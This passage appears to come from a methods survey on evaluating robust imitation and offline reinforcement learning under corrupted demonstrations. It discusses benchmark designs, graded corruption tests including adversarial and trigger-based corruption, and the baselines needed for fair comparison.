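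A fairer comparison limits the influence of each trajectory. The ρ-estimator does this by giving each trajectory a score between −1 and 1. It requires too much computation for training, but is practical for choosing among a few finished policies. If up to 50 of 1,000 held-out trajectories are bad, replacing them can change the total score by at most 100, so a policy that leads by more than 100 would also lead on the clean trajectories.

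Such a lead is impossible if two policies differ only in rare situations. If they behave differently on 2% of trajectories, for example, the total cannot exceed 20. Choosing between them then requires verified records of those situations or trials in a simulator.

### A widely used benchmark design

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted 30% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots, altering states, actions, rewards or next states one kind at a time. In the random version, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions and next states. In the adversarial version, they used a previously trained value function to find harmful changes of limited size. They tested the trained policies in an uncorrupted simulator and averaged the results over four training runs.

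Ordinary BC lost an average of 0.4% of its score under random corruption and 13.4% under adversarial corruption, while the most fragile method lost about 70% under each. But BC does not use rewards or next states, so half of the experiments left its training data unchanged. The table separates those experiments from the rest and averages BC's published scores over the three robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

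| What the researchers corrupted | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or next states, which BC ignores | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| States | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 11.6 |

Adversarial changes to the actions thus halved BC's score, but the average of 13.4% hides this drop. Random changes to the actions did no harm, probably because the noise averages to zero. BC's score also had little room to fall, since the data came from an agent that was still learning and even the unaffected policy scored only 24.

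Later studies mostly extend this design. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) corrupts all four elements of the data together. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) applies the same kinds of noise to methods that learn from sequences. *ADG* (2025) keeps the 30% rate but also cuts some datasets to 10% and 1% of their size, because corruption does more damage when data are scarce. Testing on smaller datasets is useful for imitation learning, where demonstrations are usually few.

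*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) also corrupts the data an agent collects after offline training. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) again uses a 30% corruption rate, with random and adversarial changes.

Testing at a single corruption rate can mislead, however. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones. On a maze task, its new method was best at 40%, but an older method did better at milder corruption.

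### Five tests, from mild to severe

A test with **random action errors** replaces a share of the recorded actions with random ones. A method that passes can handle independent mistakes, but simple methods often can too. If ordinary behavioral cloning also passes, the test cannot show that the robust method is better.

Errors that the demonstrator carries out need a separate test, because they change the states that follow. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested such errors on one Atari game by having the demonstrator take random actions at up to half of the steps. The average score was 11,453 without noise, 8,893 at a noise rate of 5% and 10,735 at 50%. Because more noise did not consistently lower the score, the experiment gives little evidence of how much noise the method can tolerate.

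Next, the tester concentrates the errors on decisive steps, where a wrong action reduces reward the most, and always uses the same plausible wrong action. A simulator or a trained value function can identify these steps. Suppose they make up 2% of all pairs. Corrupting 1% of all pairs then makes half of the decisive labels wrong, and no method can succeed on those steps from the labels alone. A method that passes at 0.75% can still learn the right action in rare but important situations where only 62.5% of the labels are correct.

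Bad demonstrations can be **whole trajectories from a coherent but wrong policy**, which show someone competently doing the wrong thing. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) offers good examples, although it studies how to remove specified demonstrations from a trained policy. In one experiment, 30 of 130 demonstrations move an object toward the wrong release point. In another, 80 of 286 episodes are mirrored, so the robot pushes a block toward the wrong goal. The mirrored movements are physically consistent, so a check for impossible motion would not detect them.

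Passing this test shows that a method can follow the majority policy when the minority is not just noise, but not that it recognizes wrong behavior. If the tester instead calls the minority's behavior correct and the majority's wrong, a learner without a verified set receives the same data and still follows the majority. A method that passes may therefore also discard an honest minority.

To test altered observations with correct labels, the tester adds a small signal to some of the images that show one particular action and leaves the actions unchanged. After training, the tester measures how often the policy takes that action with and without the signal, and what happens when the signal appears at dangerous moments. The driving experiment by Kalra and colleagues showed that measuring the ordinary return is not enough. A policy that passes did not learn to associate this signal with the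 action, but an attack with a different signal might still work.

Finally, the tester should act as an adversary who knows the algorithm and its assumed ε but not its random seed. Against RBC, this adversary would target a situation absent from most batches. Against trimming, it would insert wrong actions that the model can easily fit. Against likelihood weighting, it would repeat one wrong action until that action formed the highest peak. The adversary should train the defense on each corrupted dataset, measure the damage, and use the result to improve the corruption.

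Passing the test shows that the method withstood the attacks the tester found, so the reported result should include how long the tester searched. An attack that does less damage than the fixed errors on decisive steps is probably weak. A claim about every possible attack within a given limit needs a proof or a certificate.

### Fair baselines

Each test should include the following comparisons, all with the same policy network and data.

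| Baseline | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BC on all the data | Whether the corruption does any harm |
| BC on the clean records only | What perfect removal of the bad records would achieve |
| BC on the verified set, if there is one | Whether the suspect data add anything |
| Absolute-error regression | Whether a simple robust loss is enough |
| Simple trimming at the same assumed ε | Whether a more complicated selection is worth it |
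| The average of several ordinary BC networks | Whether the gain comes from extra computation |

Absolute error applies to continuous actions, but for a finite list of actions, a loss with an upper limit can replace it. Liu and colleagues included neither absolute error nor trimming in their tests of RBC. Simple changes like these can matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues removed the parts of their own method one at a time, the most important was the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

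All methods should get the same amount of tuning, and the tuning should not use information that a real user would lack. Yang and colleagues used different settings of their method for different robots and kinds of corruption. A user who does not know how a dataset was corrupted could not choose settings that way.

The tester should also run each method on clean data and at corruption rates above the one it assumes, because the assumption may be wrong. Evaluating one trained policy repeatedly is not a substitute for repeating the training. Even if all 20 training runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.
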